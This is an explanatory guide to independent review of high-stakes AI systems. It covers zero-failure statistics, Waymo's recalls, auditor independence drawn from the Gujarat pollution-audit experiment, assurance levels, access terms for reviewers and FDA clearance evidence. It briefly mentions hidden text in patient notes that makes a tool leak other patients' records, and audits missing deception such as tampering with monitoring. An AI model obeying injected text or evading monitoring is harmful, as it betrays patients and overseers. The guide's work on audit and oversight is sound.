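Suppose the discharge tool writes 300 summaries and pharmacists find no serious dosing error in any of them. Let p be the chance of a serious error in one summary. The chance that n summaries are all free of serious errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes, so the reviewer looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

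(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. The last column below is for a hospital that discharges 50 patients a day.

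| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 months |

If one summary contains a serious error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so it takes about 47,000 trials to support a rate of at most one in 10,000.

The chance that the rate is below the limit depends partly on what the reviewer had reason to believe before the test, so the 95% does not give that chance. Suppose the tool makes a serious error either in one summary in 100 or in one in 10,000. After 300 clean summaries, a reviewer who had thought the two rates equally likely should put the chance of the worse one at about 5%. A reviewer who had been 90% sure of the worse rate, perhaps because an earlier version had it, should still put it at 31%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*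 (2022) advises analysts to use such earlier knowledge openly rather than pick a pessimistic limit and treat it as cautious.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding upper limits together exaggerates the risk. If reviewers test three parts of a system 300 times each and see no failures, the upper limit for each part is about 1%, and the three limits add up to about 3%. But the chance of 900 clean results falls to 5% when the three failure rates add up to only 1%, so the limit for the whole system is about 1%.

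### When 300 trials are worth fewer

The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use, if they are independent of each other, and if the system has not changed since the test. Tests of AI systems often meet none of these conditions.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The discharge tool's 300 patients should therefore be a random sample from the hospital that will use it. If the testers skipped patients on more than ten drugs because their summaries took too long to check, the 1% limit does not cover those patients. Even a random sample may include only six people on dialysis, and six clean summaries allow an error rate of up to 39% in that group.

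Independence fails when the trials repeat each other. If testers run the notes of 30 patients ten times each, they have 300 summaries, but a tool that misreads a patient's notes once will probably misread them again. The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of AI judges also gives a rough answer here. If the correlation between runs on the same patient is 0.5, ten runs are worth

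10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8

independent trials. The whole test is then worth about 55 trials, and the limit is 5.5% instead of 1%. A test without failures can't reveal the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count patients, which gives a limit of about 10%. The testers would have learned more by running 300 patients once each.

The 1% limit holds only if the pharmacists who check the answers notice every serious error. If they would catch only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

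### What an update does to old evidence

When a supplier replaces the model, the clean trials apply to software the hospital no longer uses. The new version may be better, but Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

US drivers must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped but then drove on too early, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, the software had driven more than 100 million miles, and NHTSA (2025) thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

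Waymo finished updating its cars in mid-November. In December it announced a formal recall and said it believed its recent repairs were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin, Texas, from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This shows why a repair needs its own test, but it doesn't prove that the update made the cars worse, because Waymo's cars were driving more miles and schools were watching for violations.

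Suppose the old version of a tool passed 30,000 cases, and the hospital reruns 300 of them on the new version without a failure. The upper limit on the new version's failure rate is about 1%, however good the old result was, because the update could have introduced a fault that affects one case in 100 and the rerun missed. To support a limit of one in 10,000 again, the hospital has to rerun all 30,000 cases.

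For a model that produces a risk score, a computer can do this quickly, and people need to check only the cases where the score changed. A language model's wording varies each time, so people have to read far more of its answers. If the supplier updates the tool every month and the hospital relies only on live cases, it will collect about 1,500 cases for each version, which is too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 500.

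### Failure rates too low to measure

In the early 1990s, engineers wanted some aircraft software to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test this. Software that reliable runs for an average of ten billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

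Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether testers could reach the target by repairing each fault they found. They extended the trend in one program's repair record. The testers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years, because common faults turn up first and the rare ones remain.

The same arithmetic gives a shorter test for software that makes few decisions. If a program makes one decision a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 1.3 years. Many medical models are closer to this than to flight software. But the test would need over 400 million cases, each with a known correct answer.

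Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who claims a much lower failure rate than the test supports must have got most of their confidence from another source, and should be able to say what it is.

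Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND. At the time, crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 |
| Miles without a single one, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million |
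| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove before launch that developers' cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

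Engineers still argue about this result. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that it is right if the miles are the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes. But developers also have other evidence before a car reaches the road. Another message in the discussion describes later work on how much the miles add to the confidence developers already had.

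### The driverless-car evidence in 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% if the estimate for human drivers is right, so chance can't explain the difference.

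These are the company's own figures, though US law requires it to report the crashes, its methods have passed peer review, and anyone can download the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads for which they already have detailed maps.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that was the minimum needed if the cars killed nobody. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes reliably. It also combines the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The total therefore describes the service's record over several years, not the safety of the current version.

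The safety case for Waymo's cars is strong when it comes to serious injuries on city streets. But a good crash record does not rule out a particular kind of failure. For example, crash figures don't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail. A client may also want to know how many different failure modes remain undiscovered. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

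Suppose two red teams search the same system separately. Team A finds 40 failure modes and Team B finds 30, of which 12 are also on Team A's list. Team B found 12 of Team A's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the failure modes, its own 30 imply a total of

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. With only 12 in common, the estimate is rough, and the 95% range for the total is about 65 to 130.

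The estimate is too low if the teams search in similar ways. Suppose a system has 200 failure modes, of which 60 are easy to find and 140 would appear only in tests that neither team thought of. Team A finds 40 of the easy ones and Team B finds 30. About 20 would be on both lists, so the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams would conclude that they had found 50 of 60 failure modes, when they had found only 50 of 200. As with separately written programs, this can happen even if the teams never talk to each other, so the client should treat the estimate as a minimum.

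Other mistakes make the total too high. If Team A tests only drug doses and Team B only allergies, their findings will barely overlap, and the formula will give an enormous total. The same happens if the developer repairs Team A's findings before Team B starts, or if the teams describe one failure in different words and nobody notices. Both teams should therefore search the whole system, using the same version, and one person should match their lists. The total also doesn't measure severity, so the 42 missing failure modes could all be trivial or could include one that would kill a patient.

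### What other evidence can add

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all ten of a company's earlier products met a standard and nothing else is known, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That leaves too much doubt for a system that could kill people, even if the new product closely resembles the old ones.

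Design limits are more useful because they reduce how reliable the AI has to be. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from something else, such as a separate shutdown system.

Limiting where the system may operate can also work while a repair is unfinished. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a repair (NHTSA, 2026). When its cars proved capable of entering closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving (NHTSA, 2026). A reviewer can check far more easily that a car stays off the freeway than that it recognises every construction zone.

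Simulation can produce many examples of a rare situation. Suppose a flood reaches a water plant on one day in 10,000, and the plant's model handles 300 simulated floods without a failure. Its failure rate in floods is then at most about 1%, so floods should cause a failure on no more than one day in a million. Waiting for 300 real floods would take over 8,000 years. But the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the estimate of how often floods occur, and it covers only the dangers somebody thought to simulate. The reviewer should compare some simulated cases with real ones before relying on the result.

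Staged use adds real cases to the test evidence while people can still catch errors. Kalra and Paddock expected pilot studies to be an essential step for driverless cars, and regulators to revise the rules as evidence came in. A hospital could have pharmacists check every summary for the first 3,000 patients, then a random half of later summaries, and return to full checks after any update or serious error. It would use the results of each stage to decide how much it could safely reduce checking in the next.

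### Honest and dishonest wording

All the statements in this table describe the same result, in which pharmacists found no serious dosing error in 300 summaries.

| Statement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The tool does not make serious dosing errors." | It could make one in every 100 summaries |
| "The tool is 100% accurate." | The pharmacists checked only for dosing errors, so it might leave out allergies |
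| "We are 95% certain that the tool is safe." | The 95% belongs to a limit on one kind of error, and nobody has defined "safe" |
| "Independent experts found no serious dosing errors." | True, but the reader can't tell whether they checked 30 summaries or 30,000 |

An honest version would read: "Two pharmacists checked 300 summaries that version 3.2 wrote for randomly chosen adults who left our medical wards in May. They found no serious dosing errors. If these patients are typical and the pharmacists missed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, or about 180 patients a year at our hospital. We did not test the tool on children or check for other kinds of error, and the result does not apply to later versions."

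## Choosing the reviewer and setting the terms

Whether a review is independent in practice depends on who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, who decides whether the results are published, and who must respond to the findings. The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480)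 on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory would cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, and randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system. At the chosen factories, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

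The other factories kept the old system, and near the end the engineers checked a sample of those too. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. The engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining.

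The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Capping extreme readings from a few factories reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power. For factories less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

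Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but they did not test it separately. They also warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

If the supplier chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's auditors had. A buyer can adopt most of the remedy used there by choosing the reviewer itself, fixing the fee before testing starts, and having a second team repeat a random 20% of the tests on the same version of the system. The buyer should also distrust a very low price. Two pharmacists who each spend ten minutes on each of 300 discharge summaries need 100 hours in total, so a firm whose price covers only 20 hours probably doesn't intend to read them all.

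But Gujarat's auditors knew which pollutants to measure, how to measure them and what the limits were. An AI reviewer often has to decide what counts as a failure and where to look, so even an honest reviewer can miss the most important failure. Tying pay to accuracy is also harder. A bonus for matching a second team's results could discourage unusual tests, and a bonus for each failure found would reward trivial findings. A flat fee is safer, and the client can use the repeat checks to decide which reviewers to hire again.

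Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations testing the most advanced AI for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. A hospital could instead list three qualified firms and pick one at random.

An AI company can also reward a lenient reviewer with early access to its next model. Having someone other than the company pay the reviewer doesn't remove this pressure, which is a reason to write access into a contract or a law.

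### Who should select and pay

When a hospital pays for a review, the supplier has much less influence over the reviewer. But the hospital may also want a favourable result, especially if its managers have already announced the launch. The hospital's patient-safety committee, rather than the team that bought the system, should therefore choose the reviewer.

For reviews of the AI companies themselves, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. The fund resembles Gujarat's pool, except that the factories had no control over the pool. If the AI companies decided which reviewers to fund, they could still favour lenient ones.

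Brundage and colleagues also consider pools run by regulators and payment by insurers, who have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk. They don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on which works best.

Some of their other safeguards are easier to adopt now. Reviewers would disclose their financial ties, and lead reviewers would own no shares in a company they review. People would have to wait before moving between a reviewing firm and a company it had reviewed. In other industries, a firm that gets more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees from one client may no longer count as independent. The paper suggests AI may need a higher limit because there are so few clients. Brundage has an interest in the growth of auditing and, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes the institute as a non-profit that wants to make third-party auditing of advanced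 AI "effective and universal".

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the audit cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
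| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; past incidents; records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
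| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice; several separate audit teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

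Even a careful audit can mislead if it covers a different system from the one that will be used. A company may run many versions of a model, including some adapted for particular customers, and its best-known product may be safer than the others. A hospital that receives a favourable audit report should check that the audit covered the version, settings and connected software the hospital will use.

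Few hospitals need to spend $300,000 reviewing one alert system. A smaller review can follow the same principle if the reviewer notes beside each conclusion whether it rests on a direct test, documents or the supplier's word.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of advanced AI had no more access than ordinary users. Companies changed the model during some evaluators' tests and tightly limited how many questions others could ask. At a limit of 100 queries a day, running 500 cases 20 times each would take 100 days. The contract should therefore guarantee a fixed version of the model and enough queries to finish on time.

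It should also cover records of the training data and its labels. The reviewer should choose which dates to read in the logs, because a supplier can pick a quiet week. To check whether the incident log is complete, the reviewer can ask nurses to describe ten failures they remember and then look for each one in the log. If only six are there, the log may also be missing a large share of other failures.

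Staff can also explain why a project exists and whether anyone wanted it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review method that combines interviews, a chart of who is responsible for what, a four-step scale for rating practices and a report template. The researchers tried it on a tool that labelled documents at a large company and another meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, interviewing 11 staff in total.

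The interviews revealed problems that a test of accuracy could have missed. The company had built the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and had not adequately consulted the intended users. The tool was poorly received in testing and never deployed. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but couldn't find out.

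This is early evidence from a small pilot. The researchers applied their own method, interviewed none of the people who needed housing, and did not collect the systems' data or performance results. They also interviewed six experts, found through their own contacts and industry organisations. Most of the experts thought the method was sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. The pilot supports interviewing users as well as engineers, but it doesn't show that such reviews make systems safer.

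The method's lowest overall grade is still worth copying. It is for reviews in which the reviewer did not get enough access to judge the system. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that the auditor should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

### Protecting confidential information

Suppliers often have real secrets, but they can share them safely. Reviewers can work at the supplier's offices on monitored computers, or the supplier can show the most sensitive material to only one reviewer, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though so far only on small models.

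Reviewers need to keep their test cases private too, so the supplier should agree not to read, keep or train on them without permission.

In a hospital, the reviewer can work inside the hospital's own computer system and export only totals. Even with names removed, a table with one 94-year-old dialysis patient may identify that person. But removing too much can ruin the review. Without dates and times, nobody can check whether a blood result arrived before the model made its prediction. One solution is to shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which keeps the intervals correct. Each record must then include the software version, because the reviewer can no longer work it out from the date.

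A reviewer of a classified military system needs a security clearance. Someone outside the office under review should control that clearance, because otherwise the office could end an awkward review by withdrawing it. The reviewer can write a full classified report and a short public summary, and confirm in writing that the summary is fair. Both sides should agree on a deadline for the summary before work starts, to avoid a delay like the one over the Minab findings.

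### Legal protection for outside testers

Many people who find flaws in AI systems work without a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers chose safer topics or delayed their work because they feared losing access or being sued. These observations come from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem was.

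Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith testing, provided they followed published rules on how to test and report flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or non-profits decide which researchers qualify, or give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. Some companies already ran researcher access programmes, but applicants with contacts inside the company seemed to do better.

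Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain legal protection. The US Justice Department faced the same problem with computer security, and in 2022 it adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. That policy restrains federal prosecutors but does not stop companies from suing. Brundage and colleagues support narrow protections only for testers who follow good practice. They warn against rules so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm.

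A hospital should read its software licence before hiring a reviewer, because the supplier may have banned testing or publishing the results. The hospital should get written permission from the supplier and from any cloud company whose computers the test will use. Hospital staff who speak to the reviewer also need a promise that nobody will punish them for it.

### When to disclose a flaw

If a reviewer finds that the discharge tool gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner, every hospital that uses the tool needs to know at once. Secrecy would protect nobody, because the flaw harms patients without any attacker. But if certain hidden text in a patient's notes makes the tool reveal other patients' records, publishing the exact text would help people steal those records. In that case, the reviewer can warn users immediately and withhold the text until the supplier has fixed the flaw.

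The delay needs a limit, or the supplier could postpone publication forever. Computer-security researchers often allow 90 days, but there is less agreement about AI. Participants in a discussion described by the UK AI Security Institute saw a tension between being open about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce a dangerous capability. They did not settle what evaluators should share. Longpre and colleagues found that without clear guidance, some researchers told only close contacts about their most sensitive findings.

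### Contract terms and warning signs

Guidance for reviewers is developing quickly. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The model terms below are for a hospital hiring a reviewer for its discharge tool. A lawyer would need to adapt them, and the supplier must accept the terms that bind it, ideally in the purchase contract.

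| Subject | Model term | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The safety committee chooses the reviewer. The supplier may object only to a specific conflict of interest. | The supplier proposes the only candidate |
| Payment | The hospital pays a fixed fee, whatever the findings. | The last payment depends on approval |
| Scope | The reviewer chooses the methods and may follow a problem into connected software or staffing. | The review covers only tests the supplier has already run |
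| Access | The supplier keeps version 3.2 available for eight weeks and hands over all incident reports. | The reviewer sees successful tests but no failures |
| Urgent danger | The reviewer may warn the hospital, other users and the regulator at once. | All warnings must go through the supplier |
| Publication | The supplier has 14 days to point out factual errors. The reviewer decides the final wording and may publish a summary after 60 days. | The supplier can block the report |
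| Response | A named executive answers every finding in writing within 30 days. | Nobody has to reply |
| Expiry | The conclusions lapse if the version, the settings or the type of patient changes. | The approval has no end date |

A narrow scope can be honest if the budget is small and the report is equally narrow. The result becomes misleading when the supplier advertises it as proof that the whole product is safe. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what they are testing for and what kind of use the test represents. This information makes such exaggeration easier to spot.

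A reviewer's freedom to choose methods is likely to cause arguments. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which a company's own teams assess its model and safeguards, and outsiders play a supporting role. Brundage and colleagues, however, think auditors must be able to set their own measures and standards of success.

A veto over publication does the most damage to readers outside the hospital. Suppose a supplier's customers commission ten reviews and four find a serious fault. If the supplier blocks those four, other buyers will see only the six favourable reports and get a misleading picture, even though everything in them is true. Letting the supplier correct factual errors is acceptable, as long as the reviewer keeps a record of the supplier's objections and has the final say.

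### Turning findings into a decision

Before testing begins, the hospital should write down which results would make it stop, restrict or proceed with the system. If it waits for the results, people who want the launch may persuade themselves that any fault is acceptable. Here are three invented findings about the discharge tool:

| Finding | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Some summaries give an old dose of a blood thinner, and staff rarely notice | Restrict: doctors write the summaries for patients on blood thinners | The supplier repairs the fault and the reviewer tests the repair |
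| Some summaries leave out a routine appointment | Proceed | Clerks compare every summary with the booking system |
| The log does not show which version wrote a summary | Stop | The supplier adds the version number before launch |

The missing version number harms nobody directly, but it is easy to add, and without it the hospital could not investigate an error properly or tell whether the review still applied. The restriction on using the tool for patients on blood thinners also needs enforcing, preferably by having the software block the tool for them rather than by sending doctors a memo that they may forget.

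Some risk will remain after the repairs, and someone with authority over safety should sign to accept it. In a hospital this could be the chief medical officer, in a utility the executive responsible for safe operation, and in the armed forces a commander who can take the system out of use. The project manager is a poor choice because a delay would count as the manager's failure. The reviewer should not accept the risk either, because doing so would give the reviewer a reason to defend the launch. The reviewer signs only for the accuracy of the report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results.

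The person who signs needs to see the risk in numbers. The test of 300 summaries found no serious dosing errors, but there could still be up to about 180 a year. If tests show that pharmacists catch 90% of such errors, up to about 18 a year could still reach patients. The chief medical officer can compare that with the number of serious errors in summaries that doctors write themselves. If nobody knows that number, the hospital should measure it before deciding.

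A signed decision might read: "I accept that up to about 18 serious dosing errors a year may reach patients, provided a pharmacist checks every summary. This decision covers version 3.2 for adults on medical wards who do not take blood thinners. It ends on 1 June, or earlier if the version changes or a serious error reaches a patient." If the executive rejects one of the reviewer's findings, the record should include the executive's reasons and the reviewer's reply, and both should go to the hospital's board before the launch.

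## What the rules require in medicine, defence and infrastructure

The law requires some checks on a high-stakes system whether or not anyone hires a reviewer. The reviewer should find out which of these have already been done and ask for the results. This saves work and shows the client what the law leaves unchecked. The client needs to know this because a supplier may present the legal minimum as proof that its product is safe.

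### Clearance by similarity in the US

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the US usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and software that reads scans counts as a device. Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer names a similar product already on sale, the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one. FDA staff examine the manufacturer's evidence but don't normally test the software themselves.

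A new kind of device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, in which the manufacturer must show that the product is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Few AI products take either route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023. About 97% were cleared through 510(k), and only three had premarket approval.

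The evidence behind a clearance is often thin. Only 53% of the 691 devices had any study details, and only six had a reported randomised trial. The number of participants was reported for fewer than half, with a median of 300. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that about 23% of AI devices for bones and joints had no reported clinical testing. Their manufacturers relied on similarity to the predicate.

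Small studies are a bigger problem when each device becomes the predicate for the next. Suppose the first product detects 90% of cases. If the maker of a second product tests it on 300 patients with the disease, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a drop to 87%. After five drops of that size, sensitivity would be 75%, even though each product looked about as good as the one before. Nobody knows how often this happens, but Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in evidence can spread along these chains because many predicates had little clinical testing.

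Clearance is still useful to a reviewer. For most cleared devices, the FDA publishes a summary that gives the intended use, the predicate and usually an outline of the tests. The reviewer can compare the intended use with the hospital's planned use. If the FDA cleared a product for adults and the hospital wants to use it on children, the clearance provides no evidence for that use.

The reviewer should also ask about updates. A manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the FDA can authorise a plan for certain changes in advance. The hospital should ask for a copy of any such plan, because it allows the manufacturer to make those changes to the model without a new clearance.

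### Software that needs no clearance

Many hospital tools never go through this process. In 2016 a US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must use ordinary medical information, such as a patient's test results, and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

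That last condition concerns what a professional could do, so the software would still qualify even if a doctor on a busy ward, with 30 seconds per patient, never opened the explanation. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

The boundary has been hard to enforce. Guidance from 2022 listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device, but hundreds of hospitals had already adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite that model as a warning about cleared devices, though it better illustrates what can happen outside clearance.

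Software that only drafts clinical notes, the most common use of AI in US hospitals, generally needs no clearance either. A tool that writes discharge summaries would probably be treated the same way, even though a wrong dose in a summary could kill someone. The hospital's own review may be the only outside check on these products.

### How often cleared devices have shown a benefit

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

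| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the public register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measured patients' health | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured how accurately a device detected disease. Companies sponsored 32 of them. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older people. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials.

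The true number of devices with evidence of benefit is probably higher than three. The researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed one that a university ran later. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. If software measures the width of a blood vessel as accurately as a radiologist and does it faster, an accuracy study may be enough. But a device meant to save lives by giving a warning can be accurate and still help nobody, for example because staff had already noticed the problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the FDA does some monitoring that the public can't see.

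### What recalls can and cannot reveal

Researchers also study recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product. For software, this often means an update rather than a physical return.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving only 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. About 43% of all the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may reflect the age of the products, because a device on sale for only a year can't have had a late recall yet.

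Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. They suggest that clearance could expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

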